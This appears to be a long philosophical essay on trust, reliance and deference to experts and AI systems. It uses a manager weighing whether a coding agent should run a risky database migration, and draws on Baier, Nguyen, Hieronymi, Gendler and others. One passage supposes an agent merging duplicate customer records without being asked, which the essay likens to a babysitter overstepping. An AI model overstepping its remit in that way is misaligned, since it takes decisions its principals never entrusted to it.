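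Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable, roughly, if anyone using it expects her own estimate to score better than any other particular number. Dorst and colleagues also prove a general version that isn't limited to a single quantity. Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof of the general version, using a measure from the philosopher Jason Konek that makes the link with decisions easier to see. Konek's measure counts an error whenever someone's probabilities would lead her to accept a gamble that turns out to lose or reject one that would have won, and the size of the error is the amount of money at stake.

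The proof requires greater accuracy on every reasonable measure, not just one. In another of their examples, put in terms of rain, a forecaster says 90 per cent half the time and 40 per cent the other half. It rains on 80 per cent of the days when she says 90, and never when she says 40. Her average squared error is 0.165, against 0.24 for someone who always says 40 per cent. But suppose the capes cost $85 and still sell for $100. The forecaster will order whenever she says 90 per cent, and each order will lose $5 on average, so the shopkeeper would do better to ignore her and never order.

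The coding agent could be in the same position. Suppose the highest figure it gives is 99.9 per cent, and the manager thinks jobs given that figure succeed 99.5 per cent of the time. The difference doesn't matter for a routine change with a threshold of 80 per cent, but the unchecked migration has a threshold of about 99.8 per cent, so the agent would go ahead and she would not. She can accept that its estimates are better than hers on average and still refuse to let it make this decision, because its slight overconfidence does harm only when the threshold is near the top of the scale.

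### Using the advice well

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, prefers to treat an AI system's output as one strong reason among the user's others. He also discusses a view he calls AI preemptionism, which holds that the output of a sufficiently authoritative system should replace the user's own reasons. A view of this kind would support the objection that a person who admits to being the worse judge should not correct the better one. The main argument for preemptionism is that if a system has a record of reliably outperforming the user, any mixing of her opinion with its output can only lower her accuracy.

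The track-record argument is right about one way of combining a forecast with one's own opinion. Suppose the shopkeeper averages the forecast with her original 40 per cent. Even when the forecaster says 100 per cent, she arrives at 70, just below the threshold, so she never orders and makes nothing. Handing over the decision would have earned her $0.90. Her mistake is to count her earlier opinion again after hearing from someone who knows more. The shopkeeper who earns $1.40 instead asks how often it rains when this forecaster gives this figure, and makes no further use of her earlier opinion.

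The listener therefore has to know something about the forecaster that the forecaster doesn't know about herself. When a reader of *Local Trust* pointed this out, the reply was that the forecaster is an expert on rain, but not necessarily on the quality of her own judgement. That is plausible, since people who forecast well can be too confident or too cautious. But according to the reply, only the listener's view of the forecaster's figures matters to the account. The account does not ensure that this view is correct.

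A mistaken correction can cost more than a sound one saves. If it really rains on 75 per cent of the days when the forecaster gives that figure, each order on those days is worth $3, and the shopkeeper gives up an average of $0.75 a day by refusing to order. Had her correction been right, refusing would have saved her $0.50 a day. She would also need nearly four years to gather the evidence for a correction of five percentage points, because it takes about 340 forecasts of 75 per cent before the gap between 70 and 75 is twice the standard error, and she gets one such forecast every four days. Someone who merely feels that a good forecaster is overconfident should probably let the forecaster decide, though experiments in which people override AI advice suggest that this kind of restraint is difficult.

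Lange lists four conditions under which a user should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system:

- the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Otherwise, he says, she should defer. These conditions are easier to apply than a table of probabilities, and the first fits the manager well, since her evidence about the agent comes from code changes, not migrations. But she can't use them to decide how much weight to give a doubt. For example, a known error of five points is a recurring error, but it should change the shopkeeper's decision at only a few prices.

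He also warns that specialists who always defer may lose the skill to check a system's output. He expects his account to reduce this danger, because users who watch for reasons not to defer must stay engaged. He offers no evidence that it would, and if those reasons rarely arise, an engineer who keeps accepting the agent's figures will get little practice at spotting a wrong one.

### Choosing and doing

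In the mathematics, an expert only selects an option, and the option is worth the same whoever selects it, as a box of capes is. The result of a migration, however, depends on who carries it out. An agent might estimate the risks perfectly and then mishandle the old records, or do the work flawlessly but estimate its own chances of success very badly. Someone who completely trusts the agent's probabilities therefore has reason to consult it about the migration and, at most, to let it decide whether the work should start, but whether the agent should do the work depends on its ability.

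The technician knows why the delivery was late, and she can explain it to the supervisor in ten minutes. He can then make the call knowing nearly everything she knows. If her advantage were instead skill at calming angry people, she couldn't pass it on in a briefing, and he would have to choose between her skill and his own.

The account also assumes that the expert decides with the trustor's gains and losses in mind. A forecaster who works on commission for the cape supplier might be just as accurate but still order capes too often. The shopkeeper could sensibly ask for her forecast but not let her place the order.

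Keeping the decision also takes time and skill. If the supplier needs the order before the forecast comes out, the shopkeeper's best remaining choice is to let the forecaster place it. If the manager kept every decision in the migration for herself, the agent would have to stop at each of the four thousand records that do not fit, report its estimate and wait for her. She could set a rule in advance for the common cases and decide only the unusual ones herself, if she knows enough about the old formats to recognise them. If she doesn't, she will end up approving whatever the agent proposes, which takes longer than letting it decide.

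## The view that trust is more than belief in reliability

Even with a tested backup and odds she accepts, the manager may not want the agent to run the migration. Most philosophers who write about trust think it means relying on someone "plus some extra factor", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. On this view, the manager can expect the agent to succeed and still not trust it, so her reluctance need not mean she has overlooked a possible loss. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is. It is also unclear why lacking it should keep anyone from handing over a task, since people rely every day on things they don't trust.

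### Goodwill and discretion

Much of the later discussion starts from Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they relied only on his habits. To trust him, they would have had to rely on his goodwill towards them, and that kind of reliance leaves a person open to betrayal.

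Someone can be sure that a person will treat them well without trusting that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around to fantasize about. If they found out, they might still expect the same treatment, but they would no longer call him trustworthy. The example is an objection to Hardin's view that trustworthy people act from an interest in keeping the relationship going.

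The women care about the motive for its own sake. The manager probably doesn't care in that way about what lies behind the agent's code, so goodwill would have to matter to her for some other reason, and Baier provides one. Trusting someone with a thing means letting him look after it, which involves decisions that nobody has spelled out. Even a child who takes a letter to the corner mailbox has some discretion. If the mailbox is sealed, as happens in Washington on Inauguration Day, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge. Someone with bad intentions can use the same freedom to do harm and then pass it off as an honest mistake. Baier says that a sensible person who comes to think only fear keeps someone in line will leave them almost no discretion.

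The migration includes about four thousand records that don't fit the new structure. The 980 sound changes show what the agent does when someone has described the job and an engineer reads the result, but much less about what it would do with a record nobody foresaw. On Baier's account, the manager may lack confidence that the agent would treat those records with her interests in view. She may also fear that it would do too much. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. Even if she means well, she has taken charge of something the parents never entrusted to her. An agent that merged apparently duplicate customer records without being asked would be making the same mistake.

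The supervisor's refusal fits this account less well. He doesn't doubt that the technician wishes the firm well, and any doubt he has is about her skill with angry customers. There are also cases of trust without goodwill. Onora O'Neill points out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism. Richard Holton describes the reverse case, a confidence trickster who relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

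### Optimism, decision and commitment

Karen Jones's early account keeps goodwill but treats trust as partly a feeling. She describes trust as an attitude of optimism that the other person's goodwill and competence extend to the matter at hand, along with an expectation that the person will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". The manager could write down 98 per cent and still not feel optimistic. In her later Tanner Lectures, Baier similarly describes trust as having a special "feel" that people notice most when it is gone, for example after moving from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one.

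The manager could also think the agent will do the work well but not expect it to be influenced by the fact that the company is counting on it. Jones made this expectation a condition of trust because people sometimes mind being counted on, even by someone whose good opinion they don't mind. She later gave up the appeal to goodwill. If goodwill means friendly feeling, it is too narrow, and if it includes conscientiousness and the like, it means little more than having some positive motive. On her newer view, a trustworthy person takes the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what he is counting on her to do.

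Holton thinks a person can decide to trust. In a drama exercise called a trust circle, someone closes her eyes, the group spins her around until she loses her bearings, and she falls backwards for them to catch her. Holton says she can decide to trust them even if she is quite unsure that they will catch her. Reliance, as he defines it, doesn't require belief. Trust adds to reliance what he calls the participant stance, the attitude we take towards people we hold responsible for what they do. This stance brings a readiness to feel betrayed.

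If Holton is right, the manager doesn't need to become any surer of the agent to trust it. Either she hasn't decided to trust it, or she doesn't see it as something she could hold responsible. This describes her position accurately but doesn't explain why she hasn't decided. Critics also doubt that relying on someone you regard as responsible is enough for trust. Hawley imagines a partner who comes to rely on her to cook dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person, but she has never agreed to do this and would resent his making it a matter of trust.

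Hawley therefore bases trust on commitments. Trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The commitment may be explicit or come with a role, and it need not be their motive for acting. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust applies.

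This helps with the case of the technician, who has reason to want to know whether her supervisor distrusts her. If talking to customers is part of her job, then on Hawley's account he does distrust her about this call. If it isn't, he has only chosen not to rely on her, as he might with a busy colleague. But the account has counterexamples. Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance against borrowers defaulting. He believes they are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on it, but it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them. Andrew Kirton describes a sailor in the water after his ship sank, who trusted the navy's rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first. He felt betrayed when they did their duty.

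### No longer asking the question

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a kind of trust that none of these accounts captures. Another driver lost control on a narrow country road and hit his car head-on. Afterwards, Nguyen would have judged the average driver's goodwill and responsiveness exactly as he had before, and he relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer drive without suspicion. He had lost a settled state of mind that he hadn't noticed while he had it.

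Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". The attitude has two levels. The trustor is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P, and also to deflect questions about whether she should accept it. Strong enough evidence can still make her question it. One uneven paving stone doesn't end anyone's trust in the pavement, but an earthquake may leave people unable to walk on solid ground without thinking about it. Nguyen compares trust to a firm intention. People can't reconsider everything all the time, so they settle some questions and save their attention for others.

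A person can have all the evidence she needs and still lack this attitude. A novice rock climber may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and have every reason to think her belayer, the partner who holds the rope, is competent. Yet halfway up the wall, relying on both for her life, she can't stop worrying about them. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners repeatedly climb slightly above their last anchor point and jump off until falling bores them. They can give the climb their full attention only after this practice.

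Nguyen's account explains the manager's reluctance better than the others do, because it explains what she would lose by relying on the agent without trusting it. She could hand over the migration despite her doubts, but she would lie awake wondering about it or get up at night to read the logs. If she was using the agent to free her attention, much of the benefit would be gone. A calculation could include this loss, so a defender of the threshold rule can accept the explanation. But the loss depends on her state of mind, which the agent's record does not directly affect.

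Lacking the attitude isn't always a fault. If the agent fails one time in fifty and the company has no backup, the manager should ask questions about the migration. Nguyen's account explains how she might fail to trust an agent she has good reason to rely on, but it doesn't show that she would be better off trusting it.

### Hieronymi's defence of belief

Holton and Jones both allow that a person can trust someone without believing that they will do what they are trusted to do. Hieronymi (2008) argues in *The Reasons of Trust* that such trust is incomplete. *Trust in the guise of belief* lists Hieronymi and Baier among philosophers who treat trust as a kind of belief, and Jones among those who don't.

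Hieronymi thinks two things can happen in the trust circle. The person about to fall may conclude that the others will catch her. If she is still afraid, she can dismiss the fear as irrational. Or she may be unable to reach a conclusion and let herself fall anyway, because it will help the group or because refusing would hurt people's feelings. Her fear is then a reasonable response to her doubt. Hieronymi calls this second case entrusting, as distinct from full-fledged trust.

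Another of her examples shows why the difference matters. A man and a woman agree in the morning to meet for dinner. He later learns that her friends are celebrating a promotion that evening at her favourite restaurant. He doubts that she will keep their appointment, but he goes anyway and finds her there. When he tells her that he overcame his doubts, she is unlikely to be flattered. He acted more trustingly than someone who stayed at home, but she can fairly complain that he should not have doubted her.

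Hieronymi also considers a friend who gives away a secret. In one version, the person who confided it was sure the friend would keep it. In the other, she had doubts but confided it anyway to strengthen the friendship. The secret and the friend's wrongdoing are the same in both, but Hieronymi thinks the first version hurts more because there was more trust to betray. If trust were simply a matter of how much betrayal one risks, there would be no reason for this difference.

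From this, Hieronymi concludes that we trust someone to do something only to the extent that we have a trusting belief that they will do it. Other kinds of reasons, such as the good that trusting would do, cannot add to our trust. She argues that to believe something is to settle the question of whether it is true. A supervisor who becomes convinced that trusting the technician would help her career has instead settled whether trusting her would be good. He may now want to trust her, or act as if he did, but this does not make him believe that the call will go well. The more he has to rely on such reasons to make up for a lack of confidence, the less he trusts her.

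Holton has a reply for cases where trusting consists of believing. He thinks that if a friend accused of a serious mistake denies it, one can decide to trust her to tell the truth, and the belief will follow. Hieronymi answers that such a belief would be unstable. Someone who knew that he believed his friend only because he had wanted to trust her would see that he had no grounds for the belief and, if rational, would lose it.

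Hieronymi argues that trust requires a special kind of belief, not just confidence. If someone believes a friend because her statements have usually turned out to be true, Hieronymi says, he is treating her like a good thermometer. If she is wrong, he has been disappointed but not betrayed. A trusting belief is more like a belief about one's own future. Someone who plans to attend a lecture expects to be there because the topic looks interesting and the speaker is a friend, not because she has predicted her attendance from her psychology. Similarly, the trustor bases his expectation on the other person's reasons to act, above all that he is relying on her, and takes her competence and good intentions for granted. Hieronymi offers this account only as a sketch.

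By this standard, the manager's confidence in the agent is not trust, however high it is. It is a prediction from 1,000 cases, and more cases would only improve the prediction. Hieronymi and Holton disagree about whether trust requires belief, but neither thinks a success rate is enough for trust.

Unlike Jones, Hieronymi adds no separate attitude to the belief, because it is hard to say how anyone would come to have one. If people could adopt it at will, as they can imagine world peace, they could trust insincerely, which doesn't seem possible. If it came over them, like hunger, nobody could call it unjustified. Nguyen's attitude seems to avoid both problems, because people acquire it gradually, like a habit, and habits can be criticized as unreasonable.

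### Wanting to trust and being unable to

Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car although they think he may well misuse it. They hope that showing him trust now will make him more responsible in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and Victoria McGeer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes on such parents, emphasizes the hope in it. Because the parents half expect to be let down, it is arguably an exception to Baier's rule that trust is open to betrayal. Hieronymi would say that they are entrusting the car to him without yet trusting him with it.

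This is partly a disagreement about a word, but the parents' hope also raises a difficulty for Hieronymi's sharp division between reasons. Suppose the supervisor thinks the technician has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the account if he listens in, and a 98 per cent chance if he leaves the call to her, because being trusted would make her do better. If he made the call himself, his chance would be 97 per cent. The good effect of trusting her is then a reason to expect success, so it can support belief on Hieronymi's own terms. Hieronymi's sketch even makes the trustor's reliance the other person's central reason to act. The parents' case differs if they expect this weekend to go badly and hope for improvement next year. Their hope gives them a reason to lend the car, but no reason to believe that it will come back undamaged on Sunday.

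The effect also depends on how the other person sees the offer. Hieronymi notes that someone who learns that a friend doubted her, and confided in her only to build trust, may feel distrusted. She may welcome the chance to earn more trust if she thinks the doubt was reasonable, but otherwise she may resent the gesture as high-handed.

Suppose the supervisor thinks it would be good for the technician and the department if he trusted her with the call, but finds that he can't. This fits Baier's remark that "Trust me!" is for most of us an invitation that we cannot accept at will. On Hieronymi's account, he can't because his reasons all concern the benefits of trusting, not how the call will go. Holton's account explains the case less well, because if trust were a matter of decision, someone with good reasons to trust ought to be able to do it. The supervisor can decide to let her make the call,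 and he can do so hopefully, as the parents McGeer describes do. That is worth something to the technician, but he would probably still say that he doesn't really trust her with it.

Hieronymi's account does less well if the supervisor believes, for the right sort of reasons, that the call will go well, but still can't stop himself hovering by the technician's desk. On her account, he already trusts the technician and merely has an anxiety he disowns. But it is odd to say this of someone who keeps interrupting. Nguyen would say that he has good reason to trust her but doesn't yet do so. The two kinds of inability also call for different remedies. A supervisor who doubts the outcome needs evidence, perhaps from a few calls to less important customers. One who is confident of the outcome and still hovers needs practice in staying away, much as the climber needs practice in falling.

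### Why checking lessens trust

Mayer and colleagues treated monitoring as a sign that a person isn't taking the risk. The philosophical accounts give several reasons why monitoring should affect trust itself. Checking removes some of the vulnerability that trust means accepting. It also takes away discretion, since a trustee who must submit every decision for approval no longer decides anything. And on Nguyen's account, trusting someone means no longer questioning them, and checking is a form of questioning. The economist Partha Dasgupta says that trust matters before one can monitor what others do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia adds cases where a person could monitor others but refuses to out of respect.

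This view doesn't imply that every check is a sign of distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that monitoring reduces trust only beyond a certain threshold. *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on Baier's work, lists two opposite failings among the ways trust can go wrong. Trust may shrink into constant vigilance and testing, or grow until people won't check anything for fear of giving offence.

One of Nguyen's examples helps to locate the threshold. A researcher who studies the fallibility of memory asks hard questions about memory in general, including her own. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question it when she recalls breakfast or a doctor's appointment. By the same reasoning, the manager could have an engineer examine a sample of the agent's work every three months and still trust the agent with each routine change.

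The 1,000 reviewed changes gave the manager excellent evidence of the agent's reliability, but no practice in leaving it alone. Nguyen describes novice climbers who test the rope with some of their weight, which is very different from falling on it. Reviewing each change is like testing the rope, and the company might review 1,000 more without bringing the manager any closer to trust in Nguyen's sense. The manager would get better practice by letting the agent put minor, easily reversible changes into use without review.

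Checking a person's work can also change how well they do it. The technician might do worse with her supervisor listening because she feels distrusted or nervous. There is no obvious reason to expect a coding agent to take offence at a review, so the manager can decide how much to check by weighing the effort of a check against the failures it would catch.

### Whether machines can be trusted or only relied on

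According to Nguyen, Baier holds that we can rely on objects but not trust them. The standard example is an alarm clock. Everett and colleagues described a similar view of AI systems in 2026, that people can rely on them but not trust them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in robots only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. Some recent work on AI doesn't need the distinction between trust and reliance. A user could apply all of Lange's 2025 conditions for withholding deference without deciding whether an AI system is the kind of thing one can trust.

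A coding agent is a harder case than an alarm clock, because it responds to what people tell it. If the manager writes that deleted customer records cannot be restored, the agent may add a verification step. On Jones's later view, a trustworthy party treats the fact that someone is counting on it as a reason to act. People will disagree about whether the agent has done this or has only produced the kind of output that usually follows such a warning, and the extra step is compatible with both descriptions. Hawley's account looks easier to satisfy, since commitments can come with a role and need not motivate anyone. But a commitment presumably requires a party whom others can hold to it, and the supplier who signed the contract seems a better candidate than the agent.

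Sanford Goldberg draws a similar conclusion about designed objects in general, that we feel let down by the people who made them. Nguyen gives two reasons to think this account is incomplete. The first is that the makers of machine-learning systems no longer fully understand or control them. The second is that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's intentions. The manager is in a similar position if her engineers have changed the agent's instructions and permissions since they bought it.

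Nguyen most clearly rejects the view that people can only rely on objects, not trust them. He argues that people feel betrayed by things, most sharply by those they have built into their own activity. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but people react much more strongly when their car's steering fails or their memory starts to go. He attributes the stronger reaction to the failure of something that had become almost a part of them. Many philosophers would call this betrayal only metaphorical. Nguyen replies that even a metaphor needs explaining, and that people who still walk on the ground after an earthquake still rely on it, so they have plainly lost something else.

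The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, and he doesn't claim that a rope deserves moral criticism. Someone can accept that people stop questioning machines, and that this is dangerous, while still denying that a machine has goodwill or commitments. This position seems the most defensible for present AI systems, though it leaves open whether a later system might meet the stricter conditions.

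If the coding agent can't have goodwill or commitment, it lacks them both when it makes a routine change and when it runs a migration, so their absence can't by itself explain why the manager allows one and refuses the other. The other explanations for her refusal remain possible, and she may also distrust people, such as the supplier or the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions. Goodwill and commitment could still explain the technician's case, because a supervisor can rely on a person's commitment to one task and not to another.

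Even if an agent lacks goodwill in every task, that lack could matter more in some tasks than in others. Where detailed instructions cover the whole job, the manager loses little by using something that has no concern for her interests. Where the instructions run out, as they do for the four thousand awkward records, she may want someone who would consider what she would have wanted. She can test whether this is what stops her by removing the agent's discretion. The agent could move every record that doesn't fit, unchanged, to a separate table for an engineer to handle in the morning. If she is then content to let it run overnight, her objection was to the decisions it would have had to make.

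## The view that belief and automatic response disagree

Suppose the manager has taken away the agent's discretion, so every awkward record will go to a separate table. An engineer has tested the backup, and the manager has told her team that the agent should do the migration. Yet when she moves the pointer to the "run" button, her hand stops and she can't start it. She would still bet on the agent at that moment, and she would be impatient with a colleague who hesitated in her place.

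Some philosophers think that a person in this position has not changed her mind. Her belief follows her evidence, but she also has an automatic response that follows old associations, and the two conflict.

### The glass walkway

The best-known account of such conflicts is Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007). It begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, thousands of feet above the ground. A newspaper reporter saw a woman there gripping the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move towards the middle. Other visitors reached the middle, but many of them were frightened too. Gendler says that the visitors believed the walkway would hold, since nobody with even a slight doubt would step onto it. But they also "alieved" something she renders as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

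An alief, as she defines it, has three linked parts: a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. In the visitor's case, these are the sight of a drop, fear, and the tensing of muscles for a step back. The three tend to occur together because past experience, a person's own or their ancestors', has linked them. Something in the surroundings or a thought can set them all off, sometimes without the person noticing. The visitor is ready to step back but also intends to walk on, which prepares competing movements, and the result is a hesitant step forward.

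Gendler argues against several more familiar explanations. The visitor isn't pretending or deceiving herself, because she readily says that the glass is safe. She hasn't forgotten that it is safe, or she would do something more dramatic than hesitate. Gendler also argues against doubt, a more tempting explanation, because people who act in spite of a doubt are relieved when things turn out well. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people threw darts less accurately at pictures of faces they liked than at neutral faces. Gendler points out that nobody who hits a friend's photograph is relieved to find the friend unharmed.

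The main difference between alief and belief is how they respond to evidence. Someone who learns that a belief is false should give it up, and usually does, but the same information may leave an association as strong as before. In another of Rozin's experiments, participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two empty bottles, then labelled the bottles themselves. One label read "sucrose, table sugar", and the other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and showed a skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". Participants were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, although everything they had seen and read indicated that it was harmless. They were less reluctant than participants in an earlier study where the label simply read "sodium cyanide", but the word "not" didn't remove the reluctance entirely.

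People can't drop an alief at will, even when a lot depends on it. The philosopher H. H. Price described a man who avoids walking under ladders but goes straight under one, with no qualms, if he might otherwise miss a train. Price called this superstition a half-belief. Gendler imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a chasm and that the only way across is a glass bridge. She thinks she would cross but would still hesitate and shudder, even though she is as certain of this bridge as of an opaque one. She allows that the hesitation may fade if she crosses often enough, because repetition creates new associations.

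### A hand over the "run" button

The manager's alief might be something like "live data, about to vanish, hands off". People aren't born with a fear of deleting data, so she must have learned it. Perhaps a colleague once destroyed a week of orders with a single command, and since then she has stopped to call someone before every large deletion. The habit is a good one in general, but seeing the button triggers it whatever she believes about tonight's backup.

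This would explain why she has trouble giving a reason. Her hand stopped without her having concluded that it should, so she has no premises to report. She can say that the response is about losing data, but she doesn't accept that as a reason to stop tonight. This view would also explain why a reassuring message on the screen might not help. "This will not delete your backup" still makes her read the words "delete" and "backup", much as the label made Rozin's participants read "cyanide".

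If the manager can set a timer at noon to start the migration at two in the morning, her reaction may show whether an alief or a calculation is stopping her. The odds and possible losses are the same as if she pressed the button at night, so if she were only calculating, she would find setting the timer no easier. If an alief is stopping her, she may find it much easier, because nothing is about to vanish when she sets the timer.

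The supervisor may have a similar problem. He has agreed that the technician will speak to the unhappy customer, but when the telephone rings he picks it up himself. Gendler describes doing something like this on a trip after leaving her wallet at home. While thanking a friend for lending her cash, she searched her bag for the wallet to put it in.

A settled refusal is harder to explain this way. Suppose the manager decides, when the button isn't in front of her, to give the migration to an engineer, and defends the decision at a meeting. Gendler allows that a thought can set off an alief, so an alief may have influenced her. But her decision was considered and has little in common with a shaky step onto glass.

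### Whether the hesitation is a belief

*Alief or belief?* (Albahari, 2013) reviews the main alternatives. On one view, actions and feelings reveal what a person believes, so the manager believes the migration is dangerous, whatever she says. Brie Gertler thinks such people believe both what they say and what their behaviour suggests, so the manager would hold two contradictory beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks believing something means being disposed to judge, feel and act in certain ways. On his view, someone who has only some of these dispositions is in between believing it and not believing it.

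Albahari thinks no single answer fits every case, and proposes asking how a person would act and feel, given what she wants, if she really believed what she denies. A visitor who walks out nervous but grinning doesn't act like someone who expects to fall. Her belief that the walkway is safe guides what she does, and an alief only makes her steps unsteady. A visitor with a phobia of heights, who refuses to step onto the glass and is terrified if she ends up on it, acts exactly as she would if she thought it unsafe. Albahari concludes that this visitor believes the glass is unsafe and also believes it is safe, since she sincerely says it is safe and would bet on it.

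By this test, a manager who pauses for ten seconds with a dry mouth and then presses the button has an alief. One who cancels the run, and would cancel it again tomorrow, probably has contradictory beliefs. But she loses little by cancelling a migration, so doing so is weak evidence of what she believes. Albahari accepts that a person might leave the walkway only because she dislikes being frightened, without believing she is in danger. Similarly, the manager might cancel only to avoid an anxious night.

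We would learn more from what she lets other people do. *Just Another Article on Moore's Paradox, but We Don't Believe That* describes Luke, who is too frightened to cross the Skywalk but allows his children to cross. According to the paper, he can rationally say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is", a kind of sentence that most philosophers consider absurd. He has good evidence from engineers and from watching other people cross, but the drop looks so dangerous that he can't simply believe he is safe. The paper argues that rationality doesn't require him to overcome this. It also denies that an alief explains his behaviour, because his fear keeps him off the glass, whereas a moviegoer frightened by a monster on the screen has no impulse to leave his seat.

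The detail about the children counts against this conclusion. A father who did not believe the walkway was safe would presumably keep them off it, so Luke seems to believe it is safe but to be too afraid to act on his belief. Similarly, if the manager would happily approve the migration for another department with the same backup and the same kind of data, she very likely believes the agent can do it. If she would warn that department against it, she probably has a doubt she hasn't admitted.

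### Fear without a new mental state

Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, asks whether we need the concept of alief at all. On the Skywalk, seeing the drop causes fear, and the fear causes hesitation. These are ordinary states, and it isn't obvious what we gain by naming the whole sequence. Gendler answers that an alief can produce behaviour without a desire, whereas a belief motivates people only in combination with one.

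Nagel replies that a desire may still explain the reaction. People want to stay alive so strongly that the mere appearance of a drop may make them pull back, even though they also want a pleasant walk. This desire is easy to overlook because it hardly varies. The manager may similarly have a strong and constant desire not to be the person who lost the customers' data. Like the threshold rule, this explanation gives weight to what she could lose, but here the look of the situation triggers her desire, rather than the odds she accepts.

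Nagel also uses research on spider phobia to show that automatic associations may not explain who gives in to them. People with the phobia are as likely as others to call the phobia irrational, yet they may refuse a treat after a spider has touched its sealed wrapper. Peter de Jong and colleagues tested whether people with the phobia have stronger negative automatic associations with spiders than other people do, and found no significant difference. They concluded that people without the phobia have the negative response too, but can override it.

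Two managers might therefore feel the same jolt at the button, but only one might stop. Gendler could say that both have the alief but differ in self-control. That seems reasonable, but then the alief explains only the jolt, and something else has to explain why one manager didn't press the button.

### What more evidence should do

Suppose the agent now completes fifty migrations on test copies of the database without a failure. Each account suggests something different about the manager's hesitation, although the predictions in the last column are mostly inferred from the accounts.

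| Account | What she now believes about the migration | What the fifty successes should do |
|---|---|---|
| Alief (Gendler) | It is safe | Little if she only reads about them, more if she starts the runs herself |
| Her behaviour reveals her belief | It is unsafe | End the hesitation once the evidence convinces her |
| Contradictory beliefs (Albahari, on outright refusal) | It is safe, and it is unsafe | Weaken the fearful belief, though perhaps slowly |
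| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel) | She neither fully believes nor disbelieves that it is safe | Bring her feelings and actions gradually into line with what she says |
| A strong desire (Nagel) | It is safe | Little while the situation looks the same, though a strong enough reason to go ahead could outweigh the desire |

The easiest case to recognize is a doubt that evidence removes: the manager reads the results, says "fine", and presses the button without a pause. If reading the results makes no difference but her hesitation fades after she has started twenty test runs herself, she probably had an alief, though the same pattern would fit an in-between belief or a fearful belief that changes slowly.

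In later work that Nagel quotes, Gendler describes aliefs as unable to keep up with changes in the world. Nagel doubts this, because experience can change automatic attitudes without people noticing. Michael Olson and Russell Fazio showed White American participants a long stream of words and images, in which they hid pairings of Black people with positive items and White people with negative ones. Participants who had seen these pairings no longer showed the usual automatic bias against Black faces, and the effect remained two days later. Their answers to questionnaires about race didn't differ from a control group's, and in a related experiment people couldn't say which pairings they had seen.

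This suggests that the manager's response might weaken if she kept seeing migrations end well, even if she paid no attention to the tally. Gendler also thinks that repetition can change an alief, so she and Nagel differ mainly over whether to describe the change as a response to evidence. Whether such a response can itself be good evidence about a task is a separate question.

What people say can also change for poor reasons. In one experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid participants either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task more favourably, apparently because such a small payment didn't justify what they had said. Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack found in a similar experiment that low payment changed the opinions people expressed but not their automatic attitudes.

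Suppose the company's managers have spent a year telling customers, for no particular reward, how dependable its AI agents are. Some may have come to believe it partly because they kept saying it. Their hesitation over a migration could then come from an older attitude that stayed the same while their stated opinion changed.

### Measuring automatic attitudes to machines

This view assumes that people have automatic responses to machines that differ from what they say. Psychologists have tried to detect such responses with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and images into categories. In a version for AI, a participant might press one key for pictures of AI and pleasant words, and another for pictures of people and unpleasant words. Later the pairings switch, so that AI shares a key with unpleasant words. If she is faster with the second arrangement,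 researchers infer that she associates AI more readily with bad things than with good ones.

Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, gave this test and a questionnaire to people they recruited online around New Year 2021, and kept 829 participants after excluding incomplete and careless responses. To score each person, they took the average response time when AI shared a key with pleasant words, subtracted the average when it shared one with unpleasant words, and divided by the standard deviation. Someone who averaged 900 milliseconds with the pleasant words and 780 with the unpleasant ones, with a standard deviation of 300, would score 0.4. They counted any score above 0.2 as a negative automatic attitude to AI.

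About 70 per cent of participants said they had a positive opinion of AI, and 6 per cent had a negative one. On the speeded test, 77 per cent had a negative attitude and 6 per cent a positive one. Fietta and colleagues classified each person's two results as positive, neutral or negative, and the two differed for 723 of the 829 participants, or 87 per cent.

That result may show only that the two measures are unrelated, not that participants have hidden reservations. If the measures were unrelated, about 0.70 × 0.77, or 54 per cent, of participants would combine a positive stated opinion with a negative automatic attitude. The actual figure was 439 people, or 53 per cent. The same calculation for all the combinations predicts mismatched results for 87 per cent of participants, which is what Fietta and colleagues found, so pairing each person's opinion with a stranger's score would have produced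 about as much disagreement.

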